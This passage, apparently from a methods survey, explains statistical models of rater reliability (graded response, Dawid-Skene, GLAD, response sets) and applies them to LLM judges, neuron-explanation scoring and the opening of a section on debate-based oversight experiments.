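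Five insensitive raters still can't replace one sensitive rater. Five acceptances from them would count as much as one from the sensitive rater, but all five accept a good explanation only 6% of the time. Psychometricians measure the precision a verdict adds by its *information*, a²P(1 − P). For an explanation of quality 0, this is 0.5625 for the sensitive rater and 0.0225 for an insensitive one, a ratio of 25. Ten verdicts from sensitive raters give a standard error of about 0.42 for quality, while ten from insensitive raters give 2.1, twice the standard deviation of quality.

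This advantage shrinks for explanations far from a rater's threshold. At a quality of 3, the sensitive rater accepts 99% of the time, so their verdict provides only slightly more information than the insensitive rater's (0.024 against 0.018). At a quality of 4, the insensitive rater's verdict is more informative. A panel of sensitive raters should therefore include both strict and lenient ones.

Information grows with the square of the slope, so a few raters with steep slopes can dominate the results. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) warns of one rater contributing 100 times as much information as another, which corresponds to a slope ten times as steep. It caps rater slopes at 1 to keep the estimates stable.

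### The graded response model

Fumiko Samejima's *graded response model* (1969) extends the two-parameter model to ordered ratings. It gives the chance of a rating of k or higher:

P(rating ≥ k) = σ(a(explanation quality − threshold_k))

One can think of the rater as forming an impression, equal to the quality plus random noise, and giving the score for the band it falls in. A steeper slope means less noise. The chance of a score of exactly 2 is the chance of a 2 or higher minus the chance of a 3 or higher. With only two categories, the model is the two-parameter logistic model.

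The many-facet Rasch model compares each category with the one just below it, whereas the graded response model splits the whole scale in two at each threshold, so the same threshold values mean different things in the two models. With thresholds at −1 and +1, a slope of 1 and a quality of 0, the graded response model gives the three ratings probabilities of 27%, 46% and 27%, while the many-facet model gives 21%, 58% and 21%.

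Thresholds in the graded response model are always in order, because a rating of at least 3 cannot be more likely than a rating of at least 2. Analysts therefore lose disordered thresholds as a useful warning sign. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a many-facet model to language models' ratings of hate speech, the thresholds for a question about violence were out of order, even though the language models agreed well on that question.

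The choice to include slopes is separate from the choice of how the model compares categories. Analysts can add slopes to a model that compares neighboring categories, as Uto and Ueno do. Setting all slopes equal in the graded response model does not make it a Rasch model, because the total score is still not a sufficient statistic.

A low slope can look like centrality, the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. Here are two raters judging an explanation of quality 2 on a three-point scale:

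| Rater | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive (graded response model, slope 0.3, thresholds −1 and +1) | 29% | 14% | 57% | 2.3 |
| Central (many-facet model, thresholds −3 and +3) | under 1% | 73% | 27% | 2.3 |

The insensitive rater and the central rater have the same average rating, but the insensitive rater scatters ratings across the scale, while the central rater mostly gives 2s. We have to look at the whole distribution of ratings to tell them apart.

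Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2020), in *Identifying Annotator Bias*, applied the graded response model to evaluating computer-generated text. They treated a property of each sentence, such as its fluency, as the hidden trait and fitted a separate model for each judge. This use was new in computational linguistics, though psychometricians had been modeling raters for decades. The data came from a 2012 evaluation of systems that turn sentences into questions, and the example compares two of its six judges.

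On ambiguity, scored from 1 (unambiguous) to 3, the two judges had a kappa of only 0.21. Judge 1's thresholds were 0.601 and 1.717, and Judge 3's were 0.173 and 1.993. Judge 3 needed less ambiguity to call a question somewhat ambiguous but more to call it very ambiguous, so the judges differed in the width of the middle category and not only in strictness. On variety, where kappa was 0.93, their thresholds differed by less than 0.05. Amidei and colleagues constrained the slopes to be equal within each fit and compared the judges only by their thresholds, so they did not test whether one judge was more sensitive.

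### Prompts as test questions

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used the graded response model with slopes to study language models as judges. They treated the texts and images being evaluated as the test takers and four versions of the judge's prompt as the test questions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. Each text or image has one quality value across all four versions. Each version has its own thresholds and slope, so the slopes describe the prompts rather than the judges. They fitted the model separately for each judge, with quality having a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

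Choi and colleagues calculated two measures of consistency. For *prompt consistency* (C_V), they measured how much estimated quality varies among texts with the same score under each of the four prompt versions, then divided the standard deviation of the four results by their mean. They accept values up to 0.10. *Marginal reliability* (ρ) is the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error, and it should be at least 0.70.

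Two more measures compare the judge with human raters. The *discrimination breadth ratio* is the gap in median quality between the judge's highest-scored and lowest-scored texts, divided by the same gap for human raters. The *Wasserstein distance* is the average distance the judge's quality estimates would have to move to match the human distribution.

The seven judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models. They scored news summaries, chat replies, answers to users' queries and generated images on 20 criteria in all. No judge met both consistency standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on three of the four summary criteria. GPT-4o-mini had a C_V of 0.04 for the relevance of summaries but 0.92 for their factual consistency. On images, C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, so no judge passed.

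| Material | Points on scale | Marginal reliability | Breadth ratio | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat replies, yes-or-no criteria | 2 | 0.34 to 0.73 | 2.29 to 2.89 | 0.25 to 0.54 |
| Chat replies, graded criteria | 3 | 0.57 to 0.87 | 1.71 to 3.19 | 0.21 to 0.49 |
| Answers to queries | 5 | 0.40 to 0.89 | 0.99 to 1.86 | −0.03 to 0.49 |
| News summaries | 5 | 0.55 to 0.94 | 0.96 to 2.29 | 0.40 to 0.75 |
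| Images | 11 | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 4.40 | −0.25 to 0.22 |

The number of points on the scale is often a simpler explanation for low marginal reliability than a fundamental limitation of the judge, which is how Choi and colleagues interpret it. Judges gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a chat reply was understandable, and reliability was only 0.34 to 0.53. Yet they answered almost identically under all four prompts, with McDonald's omega, a standard measure of internal consistency, between 0.90 and 0.98. If most replies get four yeses, the model cannot rank them. The study's follow-up supports this explanation, since reliability rose to at least 0.90 for every judge when they scored the graded chat criteria on five points instead of three. Going to seven points brought no consistent further gain.

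More detailed instructions, with a request to reason before scoring, often but not always improved prompt consistency. GPT-4o-mini became less consistent when scoring how natural the replies sounded. C_V also misses inconsistency that shifts every score equally. If a typing error made a judge score every text one point higher, the same texts would still be grouped together, and C_V would not change.

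The comparison with people has bigger problems. Nearly all the breadth ratios were above 1, and Choi and colleagues conclude that language models see wider differences in quality than people do. But because each fit sets the standard deviation of quality to 1, the ratio also depends on how often a judge uses the ends of the scale. The gap would be about 3.9 for a judge who gives the top and bottom scores to 5% of texts each, and about 1.3 for one who splits the texts evenly between two scores. Either judge could rank the texts well or badly. The smaller Qwen3 model had a nearly perfect ratio of 0.99 on the verbosity of answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.18 with human scores.

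The Wasserstein distance, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.61, has the same weakness. A judge could match the human distribution exactly while giving the high scores to the wrong texts. Choi and colleagues also suggest that a large distance can indicate a lenient or strict judge. But average quality is about 0 in every fit, so leniency would mostly affect the thresholds.

When the model is fitted separately to each judge, "quality" means quality as that judge sees it. If a judge prefers long answers under all four prompts, that preference becomes part of the quality estimate. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not capture such biases. Cong and colleagues group the study with work mainly on whether model raters are reliable and agree with people. Separating explanation quality from a judge's taste would require fitting all the judges together, with one shared quality per explanation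 and a slope for each judge.

### Raters with several skills

One slope per rater cannot describe someone who is good at judging medical cases and poor at judging legal ones. *Multidimensional item response models* give each rater several skills and let each input demand a different mix. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, use this version:

logit(P(correct)) = sum over skills of relevance × (rater's skill − input's difficulty)

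The relevances of an input add up to 1. Suppose one rater has a medical skill of 2 and a legal skill of −1, and another rater has the reverse. On an input that is 90% medical and 10% legal, with difficulties of 0, the first rater's logit is 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7, a probability of 85%. The second rater's is −0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7, or 33%. On an input that is 90% legal and 10% medical, these probabilities swap. A model with one skill per rater would give them equal skill if they saw both kinds of input equally often, so it wouldn't show that they should handle different cases. An explanation could also have several values, for instance if it supplies medical knowledge but doesn't help with legal reasoning.

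Gor and colleagues fitted a model with five skills to more than 300,000 answers that 155 people and about 70 AI systems gave to quiz questions. The model calculates each question's relevances and difficulties from the question's text, so it can make predictions for new questions. People did better on questions that required them to interpret indirect clues, and the best language models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo, did better on questions about specific facts.

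The human skill profiles are based partly on pooled and assumed answers. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so Gor and colleagues combined many players into groups of up to 15 and used each group's majority answer. They also assumed that a player who answered correctly after one clue would have been right after every later clue. Both steps make people look more consistent than they are.

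The explanations can have several dimensions too. The model in *A multidimensional generalized many-facet Rasch model for rubric-based performance assessment* (Uto, 2021) gives each piece of work several qualities and each criterion a slope for each quality. Ratings of explanations might then depend on both clarity and accuracy. The formula adds the qualities together, so high clarity can make up for low accuracy, although Uto describes the model as non-compensatory, meaning that good work needs all the qualities at once.

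### Fit the model or fix the ratings?

Uto and Ueno support letting slopes vary, arguing that a model that ignores differences in rater consistency fits worse and measures less accurately. Uto adds that the equal-slope assumptions rarely hold in practice. Researchers in the Rasch tradition see unequal slopes as a fault in the instrument. A criterion may be vague, a rater may need training, or the rubric may be measuring two things at once. Sachdeva and Boudol want an instrument to work the same way whichever raters and questions are involved.

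For explanation ratings, the best argument for slopes is that sensitivity varies widely and equal weights waste information. Suppose ten raters judge an explanation near their shared threshold, five with slopes of 1.5 and five with slopes of 0.3. Adding up their acceptances gives information of about 2.03, while weighting them by slope gives 2.93. A team using the plain total would need 44% more raters to get the same information as weighting. Dropping the five insensitive raters, as a Rasch analyst might, gives 2.81, which is nearly as good as weighting. Weighting has a larger advantage over dropping raters when slopes vary gradually and there is no obvious cutoff.

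The best argument on the Rasch side is that a slope estimated from ratings measures agreement with the other raters, not accuracy. If four raters reward fluent prose and a fifth checks whether the explanation matches what the AI system did, the model will estimate quality as whatever the four have in common. When fluency and accuracy are unrelated, the fifth rater will get a slope near zero, and the only ratings based on accuracy will have almost no influence on the estimates. Raters can share such a preference, as participants in the false-trust experiment did for one-sided arguments. A Rasch analysis cannot show who is right either, but it flags the fifth rater as unusual and keeps that rater's full weight until someone has looked at the ratings. The argument is weaker for verdicts scored against a known answer, because a steep slope then means that the rater's accuracy depends strongly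 on skill, explanation quality and difficulty.

Estimating slopes also takes a lot of data. For a rater with a slope of 1 who gives 12 accept-or-reject judgments, the standard error of the slope is about 0.75, even if we know the quality of every explanation exactly. That is too imprecise to reliably distinguish slopes of 0.3 and 1.5. With 100 judgments, the standard error falls to about 0.26. Uto and Ueno accept that the equal-slope model, which has the fewest parameters, should give more accurate estimates when it fits. They report good estimates from their own model with 30 people, three tasks and five raters, but that amounts to 90 ratings per rater if every rater rates everything. Prior assumptions can stabilize the slope estimates when there is less data. The prior Choi and colleagues chose puts 95% of slopes between about 0.4 and 2.7, which pulls extreme estimates toward the middle.

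## Estimating rater error when the right answer is unknown

Estimating rater error is circular when nobody knows the right answers. We need the true labels to calculate a rater's error rate, but we need to know which raters to trust before we can work out the true labels.

Medical records pose the same problem, since the answers in them can be wrong and nobody can look up the patient's true answer. For this case, Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model that estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together. It has three parts:

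- Each case has a hidden true label.
- Each label has a *prevalence*, the share of cases for which it is the true one.
- Each rater has a *confusion matrix*, which gives the probability of every possible answer for every possible true label.

For yes-or-no questions, the confusion matrix is determined by two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the chance the rater says yes when the truth is yes, and *specificity* is the chance the rater says no when the truth is no. A rater who says yes to almost everything has high sensitivity and low specificity, which a single skill value could not express. With four possible labels, as for the agent actions in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, each rater's matrix has 12 free numbers.

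The Dawid-Skene model has no term for input difficulty. It assumes that a rater's chance of a correct answer depends only on the true label, so it treats every photograph that contains a lizard as equally easy for that rater. The model also assumes that raters make errors independently, an assumption that fails when they share a bias.

Dawid and Skene fitted the model with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps until the estimates stop changing. One step calculates each rater's error rates from the current guesses about the true labels. The other uses those error rates to calculate new probabilities for the labels.

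### One round by hand

In this invented example, three raters say whether each of six explanations correctly describes what an AI system did. The starting guess for each explanation is the share of raters who said yes.

| Explanation | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Starting guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 93% |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | 67% | 83% |
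| 4 | no | no | no | 0% | 4% |
| 5 | no | no | yes | 33% | 10% |
| 6 | yes | no | no | 33% | 29% |

The starting guesses add up to 3, so we expect three of the six explanations to be correct, a prevalence of 50%. Rater A said yes to explanations 1, 2, 3 and 6. The starting guesses for those four add up to 2.67, so A's sensitivity is 2.67/3, or 89%. The chances that those four are incorrect add up to 1.33, and we expect three incorrect explanations in total, so A's false-yes rate is 1.33/3, or 44%. The same calculation gives B a sensitivity of 78% and a false-yes rate of 22%, and C a sensitivity of 44% and a false-yes rate of 22%.

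The other step updates the labels. For explanation 2, a yes from A is 2 times as likely if the explanation is correct as if it is not (89% against 44%). A yes from B is 3.5 times as likely, and a no from C is 0.71 times as likely (56% against 78%). A prevalence of 50% means the odds start at 1 to 1, so multiplying the three ratios gives odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%, that the explanation is correct.

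Explanations 5 and 6 each got one yes out of three, so a vote count would treat them alike. After one round, the estimated probability of being correct is 10% for explanation 5 and 29% for explanation 6. Explanation 5 is lower mainly because A said no to it, and A almost never says no to a correct explanation.

EM is a "slow but sure" method, according to the abstract of the 1979 paper, and it is slow in this example. The probability that explanation 6 is correct stays near 30% for a few rounds, then rises gradually, passing 50% after about eleven rounds and eventually approaching 100%. In the final solution, A is always right and the majority was wrong about explanation 6. But the 18 answers are only 1.2 times as likely under this solution as under another in which B is always right and explanation 6 is incorrect. A program would still report A's error rate as zero, so it is worth checking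 how much worse the alternatives fit before trusting a label that overrules a majority. Even with plenty of data, the model generally needs at least three raters and the assumption that most are right more often than wrong, because reversing every label would fit the answers equally well.

### When some cases are harder than others

The Dawid-Skene model leaves out case difficulty, so it predicts too few unanimous votes when difficulty varies. Suppose five raters are each right 80% of the time. If every case is equally hard, all five agree in about 33% of cases. If half the cases are easy and half are hard, and each rater is right on 98% of the easy ones and 62% of the hard ones, average accuracy is still 80%, but all five agree in about 50% of cases.

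Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty in 2009 with a model called GLAD, for labels with two options:

logit(P(correct)) = rater skill × input ease

A rater with a skill of 2 is right 98% of the time on an input with an ease of 2, and 55% of the time on an input with an ease of 0.1. For a rater with a skill of 0.5, the figures are 73% and 51%. As inputs get harder, everyone's accuracy falls toward 50%, the accuracy of guessing between two options. But some inputs mislead even good raters. In the faithfulness study by Mayne and colleagues, all five observers made the same wrong prediction about a moral dilemma, and GLAD would have labeled that prediction correct.

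In GLAD, a rater's skill can be negative. Such a rater can tell the two labels apart but tends to give the wrong one, perhaps because they misread the instructions, so the model counts their yes as evidence for no. When Whitehill and colleagues added artificial raters like this to their data, GLAD remained accurate, while the accuracy of majority voting fell steeply.

If both labels are equally common, the log odds that the true label is yes are:

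input ease × (total skill of raters who said yes − total skill of raters who said no)

An input's ease multiplies the whole sum, so for given skills it changes our confidence in a label but not which label we choose. Modeling difficulty helps us choose the right label only by improving the skill estimates. A mistake on an easy input lowers a rater's estimated skill much more than a mistake on a hard one.

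Whitehill and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation where 50 artificial raters labeled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Every rater was always right on easy images. On hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, the Dawid-Skene model 8.4% and a majority vote 11.2%. The majority vote's error rate fits a pool with about two good raters among the 50, which reverses the paper's stated ratio of 25 good raters for every bad one. With the stated ratio, a majority vote would almost never be wrong.

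Ignoring difficulty hurts here because it gives good raters' votes too little weight. Each vote should be weighted by the logit of the rater's accuracy. Over all images, the good raters are right 97.5% of the time and the bad ones 77%, so a model without difficulty counts a good rater's vote as much as about 3 bad raters' votes. On hard images, where all the disagreements occur, it should count as much as about 18 bad raters' votes.

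The evidence from real images is weaker. In one test, 20 crowd workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were Duchenne smiles, which involve a muscle around the eyes and are hard even for experts to recognize. GLAD matched the labels of two certified experts on 78.12% of the photographs and a majority vote on 71.88%, a difference of ten photographs. Calling every smile non-Duchenne would have matched about 64%. The workers gave 3,572 labels, but labeling each photograph once would have produced at most 3,200, so some workers must have judged the same photograph repeatedly. GLAD treats those repeated answers as independent. In another test, on 100 computer-generated creatures whose sex was known, GLAD beat a majority vote with two to eight labels per image. Neither test included the Dawid-Skene model, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from modeling difficulty and how much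 from modeling skill.

GLAD lets users fix the labels of inputs whose true answer is known. Raters' answers on these anchor inputs show directly how often each rater is wrong. This improves the estimates of rater skill, which in turn improve the labels estimated for the remaining inputs.

### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing together

Adding a floor for guessing to the two-parameter model gives a more general formula, which statisticians have combined with the Dawid-Skene model:

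P(correct) = guessing + (1 − guessing) × σ(discrimination × (rater skill − input difficulty))

Each rater has two skills, one for inputs whose true label is yes and one for inputs whose true label is no, which keeps sensitivity and specificity separate. Each input has its own difficulty, discrimination and guessing level. Without these input parameters, the model is the Dawid-Skene model for two labels.

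Whether the additional terms are worthwhile depends on the data. Eighteen versions of the formula have been compared on two datasets. In the first, five dentists judged whether about 4,000 X-rays showed early tooth decay. In the second, nearly 200 crowd workers judged whether one sentence implied another. To check each model's fit, researchers simulate new labels from it and compare the number of yes votes per rater and per input with the real numbers. A p-value near zero means the simulated labels look unlike the real ones. Each model also gets a score for how well it predicts ratings left out of the fit, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

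| Model for the dentists' labels | Yes votes per dentist (p-value) | Yes votes per X-ray (p-value) | Score on left-out ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | 0.46 | below 0.001 | −8,750 |
| With difficulty | 0.47 | 0.22 | −8,699 |
| With difficulty and discrimination | 0.05 | 0.29 | −8,697 |
| With difficulty, discrimination and guessing | 0.12 | 0.01 | −8,679 |

The Dawid-Skene model failed the check on the number of yes votes per X-ray because it predicted too many split votes, as one would expect if some X-rays are harder than others. Adding difficulty fixed this. Of the 18 versions, only the one with difficulty alone passes both checks at a strict cutoff of 0.05. The version in the third row fails because its second p-value for dentists is 0.046, which rounds to 0.05.

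A model with difficulty and discrimination but only one skill per dentist scored −8,193 on left-out ratings, far better than any model in the table, but it failed the check on yes votes per X-ray. On the crowd workers' labels, no model reproduced the spread of yes votes across inputs well, and adding difficulty to the Dawid-Skene model slightly worsened its score on left-out ratings, from −5,084 to −5,097. Many of those workers gave few ratings, and some appear to have answered carelessly. The evidence for a difficulty term is therefore good for the dentists but unclear for the crowd workers. Every X-ray also had five ratings, whereas studies of explanations commonly have two or three per input, which gives much less information for estimating difficulty.

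### Scoring descriptions of neurons

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler pooling rule to compare methods that explain neurons in image classifiers. A neuron is one unit of the network and responds more strongly to some images than others. Its explanation is a short description of what it responds to, such as "lizard".

In earlier studies, raters saw the images that activate a neuron most and said how well the description matched them. This can make a description that is too broad look perfect. For example, "animal" fits all the top images of a neuron that responds only to lizards, even though the neuron doesn't respond to dogs or birds. Oikarinen and colleagues instead showed raters 15 images at a time and asked them to select those that contained the described concept. They defined the description's quality as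 the correlation, across all images, between the presence of the concept and the neuron's activation.

Raters in this design answer a factual question about an image. They never judge the explanation itself, so they cannot reward it for sounding convincing. The quality score is calculated from their answers and measures how well the explanation predicts what activates the neuron, but not how the neuron affects the network's output.

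Having three raters label each of the 50,000 test images would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. To reduce the cost, Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a piece of text matches an image. For each image, they measured how far the neuron's activation and SigLIP's score were from their averages, and multiplied the two differences. They sampled images with large products more often, then reweighted the sample to represent the full set. This *importance sampling* needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for similar accuracy, mainly because most concepts are rare and a small random sample may contain no relevant images.

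They pooled the raters' answers with Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with a *prior*, the probability that an image contains the concept before anyone has voted. They assumed that all raters had the same error rate, 13%, and made errors independently. The 13% comes from a pilot with five neurons and 300 images, each labeled by nine raters.

A yes is therefore 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7 times, as likely from an image that contains the concept as from one that does not. With a prior of 0.01, the odds start at 1 to 99. Two yes votes multiply them by 6.7², or about 45, and the probability becomes:

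(0.01 × 0.87²) / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) ≈ 0.31

With three yes votes, the probability rises to about 0.75. If one rater says yes and one says no, the votes cancel and it stays at 0.01.

When a concept is rare, two raters can agree that an image contains it and still probably be wrong. If the concept appears in 1% of 10,000 images, two raters would both correctly say yes to about 76 images and both wrongly say yes to about 167. However, 1% is too low for many of the images that raters actually saw, because importance sampling favors images likely to contain the concept. If half of the sampled images contained it, two yes votes would mean a 98% probability that the image contains the concept.

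This has a limited effect on the quality scores, because multiplying all the labels by a positive constant does not change a correlation. With two raters and a prior of 0.01, the label is 0.31 if both say yes, 0.01 if they disagree and almost zero if both say no. These labels are nearly proportional to those from a majority vote, which with two raters counts only the images where both said yes. This helps explain why this prior performed much like a majority vote in the pilot, and why Oikarinen and colleagues found that changing the 0.01 made little difference.

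Oikarinen and colleagues' other prior uses SigLIP's probability for each image, limited to between 0.001 and 0.999. In the pilot, it reached similar accuracy to the other pooling methods with about a fifth as many ratings. But SigLIP's probability can then outweigh the raters' answers. If both raters say yes and SigLIP's probability is at the lower limit, the pooled probability is only 4%, and in the opposite case it is 96%. They describe this version as a hybrid of human and model knowledge and report the result with the first prior as the purely human one.

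### Five methods for $720

The main study covered 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, with one explanation per neuron from each of five methods. For each of the 1,000 explanations, two raters each labeled 90 images. At $0.004 per label, this cost $0.72 per explanation, or $720 in all.

The methods differ in how they choose a description. Linear Explanations searches for concepts that predict a neuron's activation over its whole range, using SigLIP to estimate which images contain each concept. CLIP-Dissect uses a similar image-and-text model, CLIP. INVERT looks for the category whose labeled images best match the neuron's activations. Describe-and-Dissect uses a language model to describe the images that activate the neuron most. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also edit images and generate new ones to test possible descriptions.

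| Method | ResNet-50, prior of 0.01 | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, prior of 0.01 | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The SigLIP prior raised every score. For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect came second with a prior of 0.01, just ahead of CLIP-Dissect, but the order reversed with the SigLIP prior. The gaps between the two are 0.008 and 0.016, and each score has a standard error of 0.010 to 0.013, so the study does not establish which is better.

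Oikarinen and colleagues say that Linear Explanations performed clearly best. With the purely human labels, its lead over the runner-up is 0.021 for ResNet-50 and 0.028 for ViT-B-16, about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference if we treat the scores as independent. Because the methods explained the same neurons, comparing them neuron by neuron might give a clearer answer. The lead is wider with the SigLIP prior, but then both Linear Explanations and the labels rely on SigLIP. If SigLIP mistakes a background for a concept, Linear Explanations can pick that concept and the prior can then help to confirm it. The results with the 0.01 prior are better evidence, and they also favor Linear Explanations, but less decisively.

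### What a single error rate leaves out

Raters with an average error rate of 13% can differ widely. Suppose half are careful and wrong 3% of the time, and half are careless and wrong 23% of the time. With a prior of 0.01, two yes votes should give a 91% probability that the right answer is yes if they come from careful raters, and 10% if they come from careless ones. The pooling rule gives 31% for both. The Dawid-Skene model could distinguish the two groups if each rater shared enough images with others. The pilot is better suited to this than the main study because it has nine raters per image instead of two.

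The rule also assumes that raters miss a concept as often as they wrongly report it. People who skim 15 images and click on the obvious ones will miss many and rarely report one that isn't there. If they miss 25% of the images that contain the concept and wrongly select 3% of the others, their overall error rate is about 13% when 45% of the images contain it. But with the same prior, two yes votes from these raters would give a probability of 86%. For rare concepts, the rate of wrong yes votes matters much more than the overall error rate.

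Hard images have the opposite effect, because two raters can make the same mistake on an image that resembles the concept. Suppose raters wrongly say yes 60% of the time to a fifth of the images without the concept, and about 1% of the time to the rest. The average false-yes rate is still 13%, but both raters wrongly say yes to about 7% of the images without the concept, four times as many as the pooling rule assumes. Two yes votes should then give a probability of about 10% that the concept is present, not 31%. The pilot probably understates this problem, since Oikarinen and colleagues chose neurons with unambiguous concepts. The interface in the main study included concepts such as "ground beetle" and told raters to search for pictures of one if they didn't know what it was.

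Oikarinen and colleagues then calculate the correlation using the pooled probabilities in place of the true labels. Keeping a probability of 0.31 preserves more information than rounding it to zero, but the result still differs from the correlation with the true labels. If a concept appears in 1% of images and raters err independently 13% of the time, labels pooled from two votes correlate at only about 0.48 with the truth. An explanation with a true quality of 0.40 would then score about 0.19, even if two raters labeled every image.

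The loss is smaller for common concepts. If the concept appears in 10% of images, the labels correlate with the truth at about 0.77, and the same explanation would score about 0.31. Label noise therefore penalizes specific descriptions more than general ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the methods based on language models scored poorly partly because they focus on the top images and produce descriptions that are too specific. That may be right, but noisy labels would lower the scores of accurate specific descriptions too. Oikarinen and colleagues also acknowledge that their evaluation might favor simpler descriptions because crowd workers lack expertise, which could add to this effect.

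The standard errors come from how much the scores vary across 100 neurons. They include some random labeling error, because that error differs from neuron to neuron. They do not include uncertainty about the 13% or the prior, which affect all the neurons. A fuller model would estimate the error rates, the true labels and the correlation together, so that uncertainty about the labels would widen the margin of error for quality.

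### When several answers are defensible

All of these models assume that each input has one true label. But a rater asked whether an explanation is helpful might reasonably say yes if the reader is an engineer and no if the reader is a patient. If the instructions don't specify the reader, neither answer is an error. A Dawid-Skene model would still assign one label and estimate a higher error rate for raters who gave the other answer. As with estimated slopes, raters who hold the less common view would lose influence.

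*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *forced choice*, in which a rater has to pick one answer, from a *response set*, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable. If raters split evenly between yes and no, half may believe that only yes is right and half that only no is right, or all of them may find both answers reasonable and pick one at random. Both cases produce the same forced choices, so adding more raters can't distinguish them. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning that its instructions specify what raters should do when more than one answer seems right.

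Counting every label a rater finds reasonable, instead of only the one they chose, can change a decision. Suppose 40% of raters call a text toxic and 60% call it harmless, but 30% of those who chose "harmless" would also accept "toxic". Then 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 58% of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label. A moderator who removes texts when at least half of raters consider that label reasonable would remove this one, although most raters chose "harmless" when forced to pick one label.

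The published study by Guerdan and colleagues tested nine language models as judges on 11 tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and the relevance of summaries. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice human ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In an earlier version of the analysis, which tested eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity by the forced-choice measure and Mistral Small ranked second to last, but Mistral Small ranked first by the response-set measure.

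The datasets in these experiments contained only forced choices, so the researchers could not observe human response sets. Instead, they assumed a probability that a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this probability over the range they had measured in language models, which was 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. The 31% is therefore what can happen if the probability for people falls within that range, and it may be too high or too low for actual raters. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the full distribution of human answers with the judge's, did nearly as well as response sets until the assumed probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

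How serious the objection is depends on the question. There is nearly always one right answer to whether a photograph contains a lizard, or to which decision an AI system will make on a changed input, so treating disagreement as error is reasonable. It is much less reasonable for helpfulness, clarity or plausibility. Liu and colleagues' question about the meaning of sparse autoencoder features is somewhere in between, and their two researchers may have disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

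A difficulty term cannot distinguish a very hard input from one with two defensible answers. In GLAD, both get low ease estimates, because skilled raters split almost evenly on them. More time or expertise should bring raters closer to agreement on a hard input, but they could study an indeterminate one for hours and still disagree. An input with low ease is worth reviewing, but the review has to collect something other than more votes of the same kind.

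Where possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding an option such as "maybe", with instructions to choose it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. The Dawid-Skene model can also include "both are defensible" as a third true label, and can then estimate how often raters are wrong about whether a case is indeterminate. This requires six free parameters per rater instead of two, so each rater has to label more cases, including enough indeterminate ones.

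For existing forced-choice data, they recommend collecting both forced choices and response sets on a small sample to estimate how raters pick one answer when several are reasonable. In their experiments, a sample of 100 inputs worked almost as well as response sets for every input. This method assumes that raters resolve unclear cases in much the same way across a task. That assumption would fail if, for example, strict raters chose "no" whenever they were unsure and lenient raters chose "yes".

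## Judges, questions and arguments in oversight experiments

In most oversight experiments, the researchers know the right answer and the judge does not. They can score every verdict as correct or incorrect without estimating any true labels, so the Rasch model with a term for the explanation applies directly:

logit(P(correct verdict)) = judge skill + help from the argument − question difficulty

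### Persuasive or helpful

An argument's *persuasiveness* is how far it moves judges toward the answer it supports. If that answer is true, the movement helps. If it is false, the same movement does harm, so the sign has to change:

- Argument for the true answer: help = persuasiveness
- Argument for a false answer: help = −persuasiveness

Suppose a judge's skill exceeds the questions' difficulty by 0.5 logits, every argument has a persuasiveness of 1, and half of the arguments support the false answer. The judge is right 82% of the time when the argument supports the true answer and 38% of the time when it supports the false one. The average is 60%, slightly worse than the 62% this judge would reach with no arguments.

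An item response model needs two parameters for each source of arguments, one for how persuasive it is when it argues for true answers and one for when it argues for false ones. The source helps on balance only if the first is larger. If researchers show judges only arguments for true answers, they cannot tell whether the source helps judges or just persuades them, because both raise accuracy.

We can work out both parameters from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Its 68 human judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, gave a verdict on each claim before and after hearing from GPT-4o. In 448 sessions they heard two copies of the model debate. In another 448 they heard a single copy argue for an answer chosen at random, a format called *consultancy*. Adding up the paper's counts for consultancy gives this table:

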